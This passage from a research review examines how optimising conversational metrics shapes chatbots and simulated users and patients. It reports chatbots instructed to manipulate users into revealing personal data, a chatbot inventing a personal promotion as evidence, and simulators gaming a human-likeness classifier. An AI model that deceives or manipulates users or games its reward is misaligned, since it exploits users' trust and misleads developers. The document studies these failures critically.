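The group given the invented past had already disclosed slightly less before the characters appeared, and its average then fell by about as much as that of the group with no character, so its low average doesn't mean that the biography made people disclose less. Still, disclosure was highest with the brief remarks, which did little for rapport, so ranking the three chatbots by mean disclosure would have given the wrong order for rapport.

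The users' ratings are a separate measure of their experience, but some of the benefit may have come from choosing the character, an option the other groups did not have. Nobody checked whether the career advice helped. In one conversation, the chatbot gave the user invented evidence that its advice works, saying it had won a promotion by making its work more visible to management. The researchers warn that in medicine or after a trauma, such invented experiences could lead people to trust a chatbot too much and discourage them from seeking professional help.

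### Chatbots told to collect personal data

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to an ordinary chatbot or to one of three kinds instructed to collect personal information for its own sake. The first kind asked openly, the second gave useful answers before asking, and the third responded with empathy, reassurance and stories about other people's experiences. Participants thought they were only giving feedback on a chatbot, and learned the study's real purpose afterwards.

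A language model counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories. Its agreement with a human coder on 60 conversations was 0.818, compared with 0.32 for an older detection tool. The open, useful and empathetic chatbots all obtained significantly more details than the ordinary chatbot. The open and useful ones obtained the most, with no significant difference between them.

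King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that chatbots designed to collect personal data drew up to 12.5 times more of it from users than an ordinary chatbot did. The figure is so high partly because the ordinary chatbot seldom asked for personal details and most of its users revealed almost none. A comparison with a web form is more informative. When a form offered people a more personalised chat in return for their data, 24 per cent gave any, compared with over 90 per cent of those who talked to the data-collecting chatbots.

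People thought the open and useful kinds of chatbot asked for too much and considered them riskier for their privacy. Participants objected to the questions in 33.6 per cent of conversations with the open kind and 19 per cent with the useful kind. One felt "interrogated". None reported discomfort with the empathetic kind, although a few found its stories inauthentic and at least one asked why an AI needed the information. It asked for personal data about as often as the other two kinds, so the number of questions would not explain the different reactions.

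Some people lied to protect themselves. Zhan and colleagues confirmed that 40 participants had given false details, mostly by comparing what they told the chatbot with their records on the recruitment platform. Thirty-three of them had talked to the open or the useful kind, four to the empathetic kind and three to the ordinary chatbot. The count of personal details includes false ones, so a developer who maximised it would choose the chatbots that people distrusted and lied to.

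Checking for honesty and trust would correct that mistake, but it would favour the empathetic chatbot. Users rated it about as trustworthy as the ordinary one and were equally unlikely to report giving it false information. It could score as well as a good counsellor on a disclosure scale, even combined with a trust questionnaire. It differed from a counsellor in what its designers wanted the information for, which the users didn't know and the transcript doesn't record.

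The experiment covered a single session, and people may have trusted the chatbot more because a university ran the study. The researchers used models that anyone can download and run, and changed only their instructions, so building a similar chatbot would not require much expertise.

### Why one average is not enough

Kwok and colleagues tested how earlier disclosures affect a model's replies by giving simulated users fixed sequences of disclosure depth. In some conversations the user opened up gradually, while in others the messages were all deep or all shallow. After each sequence, the researchers added messages of matched depth and compared the replies of four language models on 26 kinds of behaviour.

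The replies differed significantly in 119 of 832 comparisons (14.3 per cent). The most common difference was whether the model accepted the user's account. In one example, a user said they were focusing on work and climbing. The model praised this as a smart way to manage energy after a gradual build-up, but called it a "shield" against what the user was really feeling after a conversation of only deep disclosures.

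When Kwok and colleagues changed the average depth but kept the peak and its position fixed, they found a significant difference in only 10 of 1,248 comparisons. When they changed depth and the number of turns at that depth together, 85 of 416 comparisons differed, or 20.4 per cent. An average doesn't show how many messages were deep, because two out of four gives the same figure as ten out of twenty. A developer could record the number of deep messages as well as the mean. Kwok and colleagues could not separate the effects of depth, duration and recency, so it is too early to say which summary would be best.

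The effects also continued after the disclosures ended. Of 38 differences present at the end of a deep episode, 30 were still detectable after four shallow turns, although the typical difference had shrunk to 58 per cent of its original size. In one conversation, a user mentioned panic attacks and then moved on to schedules. When the user later needed to find the instructions for a project, GPT-5.6 Sol gave advice on what to do if searching caused another attack.

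The researchers also compared eight models with human supporters in recorded conversations. When users opened up, three models differed significantly from the humans in how their tendency to accept the user's account changed over the conversation, and all eight did when users became more guarded. This difference is a problem for average depth as a target, because the average falls each time a user returns to everyday matters, so a chatbot rewarded for it would have an incentive to bring the user back to painful topics. The study measured only the models' behaviour, so it can't show whether people would find such replies caring or intrusive.

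### When disclosure is a reasonable target

Rewarding disclosure is most justified when the listener needs particular facts in order to help. A pharmacist who doesn't know about a patient's other medicines may recommend something dangerous. Hama and colleagues point out that questionnaires are hard for people who struggle to analyse themselves, and that respondents often give the answers they think others want to hear. They also cite evidence that people feel less social pressure with a dialogue system than with a human interviewer, which could make a chatbot useful for asking about embarrassing symptoms. Oral historians have an equally legitimate reason to draw people out, because they want to preserve the account itself.

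In a health history, however, the target should be the necessary facts rather than depth of disclosure. A drug allergy is important, yet a patient can mention it without any emotion. The reward can be based on a list of what the professional needs, as in the pharmacy study described earlier, and give nothing for further details once the list is complete. This limits how much the chatbot can gain by prying. De Lima and Yang likewise recommend collecting as little data as possible, obtaining clear consent and keeping human oversight in sensitive settings.

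Counselling is harder, because feelings may be part of what the client needs to discuss and nobody can list them in advance. Chatbots can also amplify emotion without being rewarded for it. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues saw their model escalating the emotional content of conversations and had to change its instructions. Rewarding a chatbot for drawing out deep feelings would probably make this worse. Their main trial also asked whether people regretted what they had told the chatbot, which is useful because most regret begins after the conversation ends and so doesn't appear in the transcript.

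Developers could also tell a randomly chosen group of users what the chatbot is trying to learn and who will receive it. If these users disclose much less than an uninformed group, the original score depended partly on people not knowing this. Some informed users would withhold facts that a doctor needs, so disclosing less wouldn't always be better for them, but developers would know how much of the score remains when users are informed.

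## Simulated users and patients tuned to resemble people

Many of the assistants, tutors and interviewers described so far were trained or tested with simulated users. A language model that plays a customer usually behaves like an assistant, staying polite and patient and stating everything it knows in its first message. To make it more realistic, researchers tune measures such as the question ratio to match those of real people, instead of maximising or minimising them.

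A more capable model doesn't necessarily simulate users better. *OdysSim* (2026) reports results from a benchmark that compares simulated customers with real people doing the same 165 retail and airline tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were among the weakest simulators, which the paper attributes to their helpful, agreeable manner. A much smaller model trained to simulate human behaviour scored 93.2 for its reactions, almost the same as real users (93.5).

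### A fingerprint of nineteen counts

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes Persona Policies, a method that adds instructions to a simulated user's prompt to change how the user communicates but not the user's goal, such as exchanging a jacket. The researchers tested the method on customer service for a shop and an airline, programming help, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

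Software reduces the user's side of each conversation to 19 numbers, which the paper calls a behavioural fingerprint. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) supplied the four groups of features and the human conversations for the shop and the airline.

| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 8 | Words per message, share of very short messages, politeness |
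| Information disclosure | 3 | Share of key facts given in the first message, key facts per message, length of the first message |
| Clarification | 5 | Requests for an explanation, questions in general, uncertain wording |
| Reaction to errors | 3 | Emotional words, accusations, changes of approach |

If a customer gives an order number in the first message and an email address later, the share of key facts in the first message is 0.5. The clarification-question rate relies on phrases such as "what do you mean" and "can you clarify", so it would probably miss a puzzled reply such as "the what?".

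The default simulator, running on DeepSeek-V3.1, differed greatly from people on some of these features. In the shop conversations, people averaged 9.2 words per message and the simulator averaged 54.6. People's opening messages averaged 20 words and the simulator's averaged 72.

The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the two apart from the fingerprint alone. They used a random forest of 200 decision trees, which classifies a conversation by combining the trees' votes. The human-likeness score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a conversation came from a person. The classifiers for the different models and domains were right on 92 to 99 per cent of the conversations kept out of training.

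They could achieve this without relying much on questions or disclosure. In the shop conversations with DeepSeek-V3.1, three message-length features accounted for 66 per cent of the classifier's total feature importance. The share of facts in the first message accounted for 2.4 per cent, and the clarification-question rate was not among the top ten features.

### Why the score includes coverage

The classifier was trained only on dialogue from people and the default simulator. If a new simulated user answers everything with a single word, the classifier may well label it human, because the default simulator never does this. An optimiser could exploit this mistake by making every simulated user answer that way.

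The researchers therefore added a second score, behavioural coverage, which compares the simulated fingerprints directly with human ones:

error = average distance from each human fingerprint to the nearest simulated one + average distance from each simulated fingerprint to the nearest human one

coverage = 1 − error ÷ (2 × average distance between human fingerprints), or 0 if this is negative

The first part of the error is large if the simulated users leave out some kinds of people, and the second is large if some simulated users don't resemble any real person.

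Suppose message length is the only feature, and three people average 5, 10 and 15 words per message. The average distance between pairs is 6.67 words, so the error is divided by twice that, 13.33.

| Words per message of three simulated users | First part of error | Second part | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 15 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 3.33 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 9 | 4 | 0.03 |

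The one-word users might get a high human-likeness score, but their coverage is almost zero. Three identical average users lose a quarter of a point, although they would match the human mean perfectly. But coverage uses the same 19 features as the classifier, so it can't detect behaviour that those features don't record, such as a customer contradicting themselves in short, casual sentences.

### How the search rewrites the users

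The search improves a short Python program that contains prompts and a list of traits. For each task, the program has a language model propose a group of users, each with some of these traits, and then write role-play instructions for each user. The original traits were terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity.

In each of up to 70 rounds, the language model Gemini 3 Flash edits the program. The new version creates users for five tasks, and each user talks to the agent once. The number of users per task rises from five to eight and then ten, so testing one version takes 25, 40 or 50 conversations. The program's score is a weighted average of human-likeness and coverage, with more weight on coverage as the number of users grows. An archive keeps the best program for each of several combinations of the two scores, which stops the search from settling on one type of user too early.

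A score alone is little guide to what the editing model should change. The researchers therefore give a language model the scores and excerpts from the best and worst conversations, and use it to generate a reflection of up to 300 words. An example might be that the least convincing users answered every question in full sentences. The editing model receives this reflection before its next attempt.

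The reflections also bring in the researchers' own idea of a realistic customer, because the reflection prompt asks the model to look for a lack of typos and pushback. A separate run started from users who were polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient, and the search still produced difficult users and scored slightly higher than the first run. The difficult behaviour is therefore unlikely to have come from the original traits, but both runs used the same reflection prompt.

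One program the search produced instructs reluctant users to withhold at least half of what the agent asks for. If the agent requests a name, an order number and an email address, the user should give one and ignore the rest. The paper prints ten users created for a jacket exchange, and they vary less in how much they withhold than their trait lists suggest. All ten have instructions to withhold facts, including five whose trait for withholding is switched off. One of these five, a data analyst in a quiet library, has a profile that describes complete and efficient answers but is instructed to give only a surname.

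### Evidence from the shop tasks

The resulting users resembled people much more closely than the default simulator did. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the distributions of the 19 features overlapped with the human ones by 79 per cent on average, compared with 56 per cent for the default simulator. The search overshot on some features. For example, the new users' opening messages averaged 13 words, compared with 20 for people.

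The researchers also asked 20 crowd workers to judge whether the customer in a conversation was a person or a bot. They excluded four, including any who failed to recognise an obvious bot, which left 16 workers and 87 conversations. These workers judged the new simulated users to be human 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.0 per cent for real people and 46.5 per cent for the default simulator.

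This is good evidence that the new users are more convincing than the default simulator, but the workers had been told that people may write casually or be vague, emotional and inconsistent, while bots may be too cooperative, formal or polished. The fingerprint measures several of the same traits, so the workers may have been applying the researchers' description of a human customer rather than their own.

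The classifier's score correlated with the workers' judgements at 0.49, so it accounts for about a quarter of their variation. The paper calls this a strong correlation. Much of it could come from the default simulator, which both the classifier and the workers often recognised, so it is weak evidence that the classifier can rank convincing users. The classifier was also better than the workers at telling the new users from real people. In its own tests with the same model, it gave the new users an average score of 0.657 and real people 0.956, a difference that the workers' verdicts don't show.

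A better test is whether an agent trained with these users serves real customers better. The researchers trained two versions of Gemma-4-31B, one on conversations with the default simulator and the other on a mixture that included the new users. Thirty-six people then had 239 live chats with the two agents, without knowing which was which.

| | Trained with default simulator | Trained with new users included |
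|---|---|---|
| Task success | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Chats with unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Uses of software tools per chat | 7.93 | 4.98 |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The second agent succeeded more often and took more turns, so a penalty on every turn would have counted against it. The 23 per cent improvement given in the paper is relative, and the absolute improvement is 6.9 percentage points. With about 120 chats per agent, a simple comparison of the two success rates is not statistically significant. When the researchers compared the agents within each task, the second agent's odds of success were double the first's, whereas the raw percentages imply odds only about 40 per cent higher. The result is encouraging, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

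The live customers also could not behave entirely as they liked. To stop them from copying out the whole task at the start, the website showed them details such as order numbers only when the agent asked. It also offered two suggestions at a time, one cooperative and one resistant, such as doubting the agent or withholding something. Participants typed their own words and could ignore the suggestions, but the setup still made them disclose facts gradually, as the simulated users had in training. This probably favoured the second agent. Customers who put everything in their first message might benefit less.

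### WildChat and the limits of the classifier

The strongest evidence against relying on human-likeness is in the paper's main results table. Besides the two scores that the search optimises, the table reports alignment, which compares the average simulated fingerprint with the average human one, group by group. A perfect match scores 100, but real people score less because one set of people differs somewhat from another. All the simulated users below run on the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B.

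| | Human-likeness | Coverage | Disclosure alignment | Clarification alignment | Overall alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: real people | 0.953 | 0.614 | 97.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Shop: default simulator | 0.107 | 0.046 | 57.5 | 35.7 | 35.1 |
| Shop: after the search | 0.784 | 0.602 | 89.8 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
| WildChat: real people | 0.989 | 0.700 | 92.9 | 86.0 | 81.4 |
| WildChat: default simulator | 0.073 | 0.002 | 62.9 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
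| WildChat: after the search | 0.990 | 0.533 | 56.4 | 35.2 | 49.7 |

On the shop tasks, every measure improved. On WildChat, the simulated users scored 0.990 for human-likeness, level with real people, but only 49.7 for overall alignment. They were less aligned on disclosure and clarification than the default simulator.

The classifier and the alignment score use the same 19 features, so missing features can't explain this. The likely cause is that the classifier learned only the features that best separated people from the default simulator. If a few, such as message length, were enough, it would not have had to learn how often people ask for clarification. A simulated user could then receive nearly full marks by matching people on those few features, whatever it did with the others.

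Once the score reaches 0.990, it also can't reward further improvement. A developer who looked only at human-likeness would think no more work was needed. Coverage gave some warning on WildChat, where it stayed well below the human value, but it nearly reached that value on the shop tasks. The search still chose these users because a very high human-likeness score made up for mediocre coverage.

The two declines are not equally serious. The decline in clarification from 36.7 to 35.2 is within the reported variation. The program's score of 45.9 before the search started is a clearer sign of harm, because the search seems to have made clarification worse. The decline in disclosure from 62.9 to 56.4 is larger than the reported variation, but the fingerprint's main disclosure features detect details like order numbers and flight dates, which matter to an airline and may mean little when somebody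 asks ChatGPT for a poem. Overall alignment also rose by 12 points, so the simulated users did become more like people, though much less like them than the classifier's score implied.

### What the rerun with embeddings answers

To check whether their results depended on the 19 features, the researchers repeated the whole search on the shop tasks with a new classifier and a new coverage score, both based on sentence embeddings instead of the fingerprint. Sentence embeddings are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent the meaning of a text. Human-likeness reached 0.70, compared with 0.78 in the original run, and coverage reached 0.56, down from 0.60.

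This shows that the search can improve its score without hand-picked features. The rerun covered only the shop, so it does not resolve the problem on WildChat. The embedding classifier also learned by comparing people with the default simulator, so it could have the same weakness.

The coverage scores are not directly comparable either. The embeddings separated people from every simulator so sharply that the original formula no longer worked, and the researchers kept only the first part of the error, the distance from each person to the nearest simulated user. The default simulator scored 0.46 for coverage under the reduced formula, compared with 0.05 under the original. The rerun also lost the part of the error that penalises simulated users who resemble nobody, which was the more direct protection against exploiting the classifier. If embeddings can still separate people from all the simulators,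 even the improved users must differ from people in ways that the fingerprint doesn't capture.

### Retraining the classifier and capping the score

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on WildChat data to train a model to play the user, rewarding it for fooling a fixed classifier that read the user's messages. Within 75 training steps, the simulator was earning the maximum reward by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. The drop in turn count was one sign that it was exploiting the classifier.

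To fix this, they retrained the classifier every 25 steps. Half of its simulated examples came from the most recent steps and half from earlier ones, so it could learn to recognise new ways of fooling it without forgetting the old ones. The reward also included the share of the task's requirements that the simulated user conveyed. A simulator could maximise this by copying the whole task into its first message, so the researchers gave it only a summary and kept the detailed list of requirements for the judge.

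The finished simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations for 46.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 14.1 per cent for the best earlier simulator. A valid conversation had to convey at least 80 per cent of the requirements, end properly and seem natural. The naturalness test was fairly lenient, because a conversation had to fool only one of three detectors. Gul and colleagues trained two of the detectors after the simulator was finished, so the result is stronger evidence than a high score from the classifier used in training.

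Another precaution is to stop rewarding a simulator once it seems as human as a person. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, had a language-model judge compare each simulated reply with the real user's reply and decide which was more likely to be genuine. The judge's score s ranged from 1 (clearly the real one) to 7 (clearly the simulated one), and the reward was

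reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) ÷ 6

A score of 7 therefore earns no more than a score of 5. If a judge rates a simulated reply as much more human than a real one, the simulator has probably learned what the judge scores highly, which the researchers had seen happen in early experiments. They also penalised replies whose length differed too much from that of the real reply.

When people took the same test, they mistook the trained model's replies for the real ones 57 per cent of the time in chat and 50 per cent in Reddit discussions. A perfect imitation should score 50 per cent. The chat result is slightly higher, which could mean that some exaggeration remained despite the cap or that people are wrong about how others write.

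### Patients who reveal too much

Psychiatry needs realistic simulated patients so that trainees can practise on them and developers can test counselling chatbots with them. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) identifies oversharing as one of the most common problems with simulated patients. A patient who explains their childhood in the second message gives the trainee no practice in earning trust.

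*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated depression patients with people in reference conversations. It tested seven language models with two role-play designs, Patient-ψ and Roleplay-doh. People averaged 18 words per message, while the simulated patients averaged 64 to 319, depending on the version.

The simulated patients also progressed too fast. The researchers classified each message by whether the patient was stuck in the problem, beginning to reflect on it or describing a change. Most simulated patients had moved past the first stage by about the third turn, but more than 40 per cent of people were still in it throughout the first 16 turns. People's messages were also often emotionally neutral, whereas simulated patients nearly always expressed a clear feeling.

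PSI-Bench scores each simulator by its distance from the human figure, so too much and too little both count against it. For message length, the score works out as

similarity = 100 × smaller average ÷ larger average

A simulator that averages 64 words scores 100 × 18 ÷ 64, or about 28. One that averaged 5 words would score the same.

Whether simulated patients appear to overuse certain words can depend on how researchers count them. The researchers searched for hesitations and for words associated with depression, such as "always" and "never". Simulated patients used these in a larger share of their messages than people did, but less often per 1,000 tokens. This can happen because a long message is more likely to contain at least one such word, even if the words are rare. A developer trying to match only the first figure would reduce these words, while one trying to match only the second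 would add more. Shortening the messages would probably bring both figures closer to the human ones.

Twenty mental health professionals compared pairs of simulated conversations, and their majority choice agreed with the benchmark's order 92 per cent of the time (kappa 0.82). This supports using the benchmark to tell good simulators from bad ones, but not to separate closely ranked ones, because Hoang and colleagues used only pairs at least four ranks apart. The human values are less certain. Recordings of real therapy are private, so the reference conversations came from actors and crowd workers, and a simulator that matched them perfectly would resemble people playing patients.

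Matching one patient at a time can also miss a lack of variety. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 language models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients. Among simulated patients with the same total score, answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than among real people. On most questionnaires, the simulated patients reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, whereas two real people with the same total may have different symptoms. Larger models and more detailed personas reduced the problem but did not remove it. A benchmark that compared only total scores would not detect it.

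### Ways of pacing disclosure

Developers usually try to prevent oversharing with rules about when a simulated patient may reveal a fact. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained a medical agent on simulated patients given such rules. The patient should raise one concern at a time, keep replies under about 50 words, and answer only the first question if the agent asks several at once. Some cases contain a crucial fact that the patient reveals only in response to a specific question. In one, a woman with swollen lips says that she takes "a blood pressure pill". She identifies it as lisinopril, the cause of the swelling, only if the agent asks for the exact name.

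The language model doesn't always follow these rules. In the published conversation, the agent asks the patient for the name of the drug and how long she has taken it, and she answers both questions.

In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) gave each fact about a simulated patient a disclosure level. The patient may volunteer the fact, mention it when the topic comes up, save it for a direct question, or hold it back at first because it is sensitive. Two psychology experts interviewed two versions of the patient for each of 30 real cases, one given only the case notes and one also given disclosure levels, a life story and a personality. They flagged excessive disclosure in 11 of the 30 interviews with the first version and 3 of the 30 with the second. The life story and personality may also have contributed to this difference.

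In both of these designs, the patient's prompt still contains the secret, and the model has to avoid revealing it. *DIPSY* (2026) separates the decision about what to reveal from the wording of the reply. If nothing in the patient's profile fits the question, the patient expresses uncertainty or denies the symptom. Mohta and colleagues go further and withhold the hidden facts from the language model that writes the replies. The system releases a fact only when the patient's trust has reached a threshold and a further condition is met, such as the clinician asking about the right subject. The model therefore can't leak a fact before the system releases it, but the project is in progress and has no results yet.

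If a simulated patient opens up only when asked a question, training on it won't reward a chatbot for remarks that would draw out a real patient. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), clinicians and a language model interviewed a simulated patient. One clinician remarked that the patient could not fight their way out of the numbness, which drew a fuller answer than the question before it. Nine per cent of the clinicians' messages contained no question, while every message from the language model contained one. A chatbot trained on a patient that responds only to questions would probably end up with a higher question ratio than a good clinician, even if nobody rewarded questions directly.

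### PatientAct and the disagreement over pacing

*PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) makes disclosure depend on the therapist's behaviour over the whole session. The client's trust starts at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4. After each exchange, it can rise or fall by 0.25 for a slight effect or 0.5 for a significant one. An insecure client may lose trust quickly after a perceived rejection, while an avoidant client gains it slowly.

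Each memory in the client's profile requires a minimum level of trust, which is low for difficulty getting out of bed and high for a childhood rejection. If a memory requires a trust level of 3.5, the therapist needs four slightly helpful exchanges to reach it, and one serious mistake cancels two of them. When the therapist asks about a sensitive memory too early, the system leaves the memory out of the client's prompt but signals that the subject is uncomfortable. The client may then give a short answer, change the subject or become defensive. Before writing each reply, the system also chooses how the client feels about the therapist's message and what the client does in response.

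The researchers compared PatientAct with three other simulated clients over 15 turns, using the same simulated therapist. Raters with a background in psychology scored 80 conversations from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including disclosure pacing. A high score meant the client was guarded at first and opened up as trust developed. GPT-5.4 scored all 160 conversations with the same instructions. The last three rows of the table show PatientAct with one part removed.

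| Simulated client | Pacing score from GPT-5.4 | Pacing score from human raters |
|---|---|---|
| PatientAct | 4.42 | 4.15 |
| Patient-ψ | 4.60 | 3.65 |
| AnnaAgent | 4.05 | 3.50 |
| ConsistentMI | 3.33 | 3.05 |
| No choice of feelings and behaviour | 4.75 | 3.75 |
| No separate memory | 4.38 | 3.40 |
| No trust thresholds | 4.33 | 3.22 |

GPT-5.4 preferred Patient-ψ, which puts the client's whole profile in the prompt. In one example, Patient-ψ's client described "walking on eggshells" around her partner by the fourth turn and proposed her own solution by the seventh. PatientAct's client asked to talk about something else at the fourth turn and avoided the subject again at the seventh.

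The judge ranked the other two systems in the same order as the human raters, and both scored PatientAct lower without trust thresholds. But the difference was 0.93 points for the human raters and 0.09 for the judge, so an optimiser guided by the judge would have gained almost nothing by keeping the thresholds. It would also have removed the step that chooses feelings and behaviour, because that raised the judge's score by 0.33 points, even though it lowered the human raters' score by 0.40.

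Sabour and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 may favour text close to its default style, since the simulated clients ran on GPT-4o, a model from the same family. This would fit the results, because removing the choice of feelings and behaviour leaves GPT-4o freer to write as it normally does. The judge may also have rewarded clients whose disclosures were fluent and easy to follow. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and part of the difference may arise because the human raters saw only half of the conversations.

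The human raters are the better guide here, but their agreement on pacing was only moderate (0.41, where 1 is perfect), and they judged how realistic the simulated clients seemed without comparing them with transcripts of real clients. The seven trust levels come from a study of 212 real counselling sessions, but a language model decided which level each memory required. A developer could test those decisions by recording, with consent, when real clients first mention different kinds of memory and comparing the timing with that of the simulated clients.

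## What the cases share and where they differ

In most of these cases, the optimiser moved its target metric in the intended direction. The table lists how the researchers checked whether the conversation also improved.

| Case | Metric | Direction | Optimiser | Intended goal | Separate check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues | Chatbot's questions, among seven rewards | Up | Reinforcement learning | Good small talk | Ratings after live chats | Near-nonsense without a KL penalty, no gain in ratings with one |
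| See and colleagues | Chatbot's question rate | Several fixed levels | Conditional training | Enjoyable small talk | Ratings after live chats | Best at about two-thirds of messages, by a small margin |
| Zhang and colleagues | Missing facts obtained, less a cost per turn | Up | Reinforcement learning | Answers that fit vague requests | Questions asked about complete requests | Many useful questions, few needless ones |
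| *Enhancing Self-Disclosure In Neural Dialog Models By Candidate Re-ranking* | Chatbot's self-disclosure | To a medium level | Reranking | Longer conversations | Automatic text scores | More replies at the target level, unclear benefit |
| Pang and colleagues | Whether the user replies | Up | Best of 20 | Better social chat | Blind comparisons | No preference for the new replies |
| Irvine and colleagues | Conversation length | Up | Best of 4 | Users who come back | Return on day 30 | Both rose, but the longest conversations did not bring the most returns |
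| Wu and colleagues | Length of text, alongside success | Down | Training on simulated conversations | Useful documents | Satisfaction and time of 201 people | Both improved |
| Wang and colleagues | Scientific terms the tutor gives away | Down | Reinforcement learning | A child who works out the concept | Simulated child, judge and keyword list | Better results without the penalty |
| De Lima and Yang | New names, places and dates in answers | Up | Training on stored interviews | Good interview questions | Crowd ratings | Rated below the same model with only a prompt |
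| *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* | Nineteen features of users' messages | Match | Evolutionary search over prompts | Realistic simulated users | Human judges and live chats | Convincing in a shop, poorly matched on general chat |

### Who controls the count

When a chatbot alone controls a count, it can satisfy the metric with almost no content. For example, the reranker for self-disclosure treats "I" and "my" as signs of medium disclosure. Reranking raised the share of replies at that level from 39.2 to 97.6 per cent on one collection of dialogues and from 33.9 to 95.2 per cent on another. The selection worked, which is unsurprising because most pools of candidates will include a reply with "I" in it.

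The paper used automatic scores to check that the replies were still relevant, and some of these scores measure word overlap with the reply a person gave. On the first collection, the ordinary system did better on two of the overlap scores, yet the paper infers that more disclosure does not make replies irrelevant. See and colleagues note that word overlap has little or no correlation with human judgements of dialogue, so this check could not have shown whether more disclosure makes replies irrelevant.

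Counts that depend on the user are harder to fake, but a chatbot can raise them by provoking people or by hinting at a secret as they leave. These tactics harm users more than an unnecessary question mark does. Users are also seldom present during training, so a chatbot may still be able to earn a reward for user behaviour without a user, as Meta's chatbot did with predicted hearts.

### Direction and matching

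Developers reward turn count in companion apps and penalise it in booking assistants. The right direction can also change within one application, because only vague requests need a clarifying question.

A measured correlation can hide this. Suppose the quality of a conversation is 1 − 4(q − 0.5)², where q is the question ratio, so that quality is highest when half the turns contain a question. If existing systems have ratios between 0.1 and 0.4, quality rises with the ratio from 0.36 to 0.96, and a researcher will find a strong positive correlation. An optimiser that rewards every question will push the ratio to 1, where quality is 0. Current assistants rarely ask questions, so their logs could easily show a misleading correlation of this kind.

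Matching the value measured in human dialogue avoids overshooting, but it makes most sense when the system is meant to resemble a person, as simulated users are. For other systems, the ratings of interviewers and small-talk chatbots suggest that a closer match is not necessarily better.

### What averages leave out

An average doesn't show the order of messages or the differences between users. It also depends on what the developer averages over. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined use of the chatbot Zo and found that people with very long sessions had fewer sessions, while people with very many sessions had fewer exchanges per session.

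A person who has 20 sessions of six exchanges each exchanges twice as many messages in total as a person who has a single session of 60, but a developer who maximises exchanges per session will favour whatever the second person liked. The paper rightly treats the pattern as correlational. Part of it may also be a statistical artefact, because an average over one or two sessions varies more than an average over twenty. People with few sessions will therefore be overrepresented among the longest averages even if session length has no effect on whether they return.

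Comparing distributions preserves more information than comparing means. For the shop conversations, *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* measured the share of the simulated and human distributions that overlaps, so a simulator with the right mean but the wrong spread scores lower. But the overall scores are averages over features, so a good score can hide one feature that matches badly.

### Picking the best of twenty

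Even a reasonable metric loses much of its value when a system selects by it. Suppose researchers measure a proxy P and the goal G on many ordinary replies, and express both in standard deviations from their means. If P and G are jointly normal with correlation r, then

G = r × P + √(1 − r²) × E

where E is a random remainder with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of P. A reranker that sees only P draws 20 candidates and sends the one with the highest P. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing by P has no effect on E, whose average stays at 0. Therefore

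average gain on the proxy = 1.87

average gain on the goal = 1.87 × r

With r = 0.5, the goal improves by 0.93 standard deviations, half of what the system would gain by selecting on the goal itself. About 15 per cent of the chosen replies will still be worse than an average reply. Adding candidates helps slowly. With 100, the proxy improves by 2.51 standard deviations and the goal by 1.25.

This result is fairly encouraging, because selecting harder never lowers the goal on average as long as r is positive and the distribution is normal. A poor metric only wastes some of the effort. In the BlenderBot experiment, people liked the replies chosen to get an answer no better than the ordinary ones, which is a worse outcome than this calculation predicts for r = 0.5. Either the correlation was close to zero, or it did not hold among the highest-scoring replies.

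### Errors among rare replies

The calculation assumes that the relation between proxy and goal stays the same however extreme the reply. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a small worked example in which it doesn't. A model has five possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
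| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy is nearly right about the three common outputs and badly wrong about the two rare ones, d and e. Because those two make up only 4 per cent of the output, the correlation between the two scores is still 0.93, which most developers would consider excellent. The next table shows what happens when a system draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

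| Candidates | Average proxy score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Selection helps at first because it replaces a with c. After about eight candidates, it increasingly picks d and e, and with 100 candidates the true score is lower than with no selection. The proxy score rises throughout, so it doesn't show this decline.

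Wahi also tries a proxy that overrates the common output a. Its correlation with the true score is −0.43, so a developer would reject it after an ordinary validation study. Such a study catches errors about common behaviour well, but it can easily miss errors about behaviour that is rare until a system selects for it.

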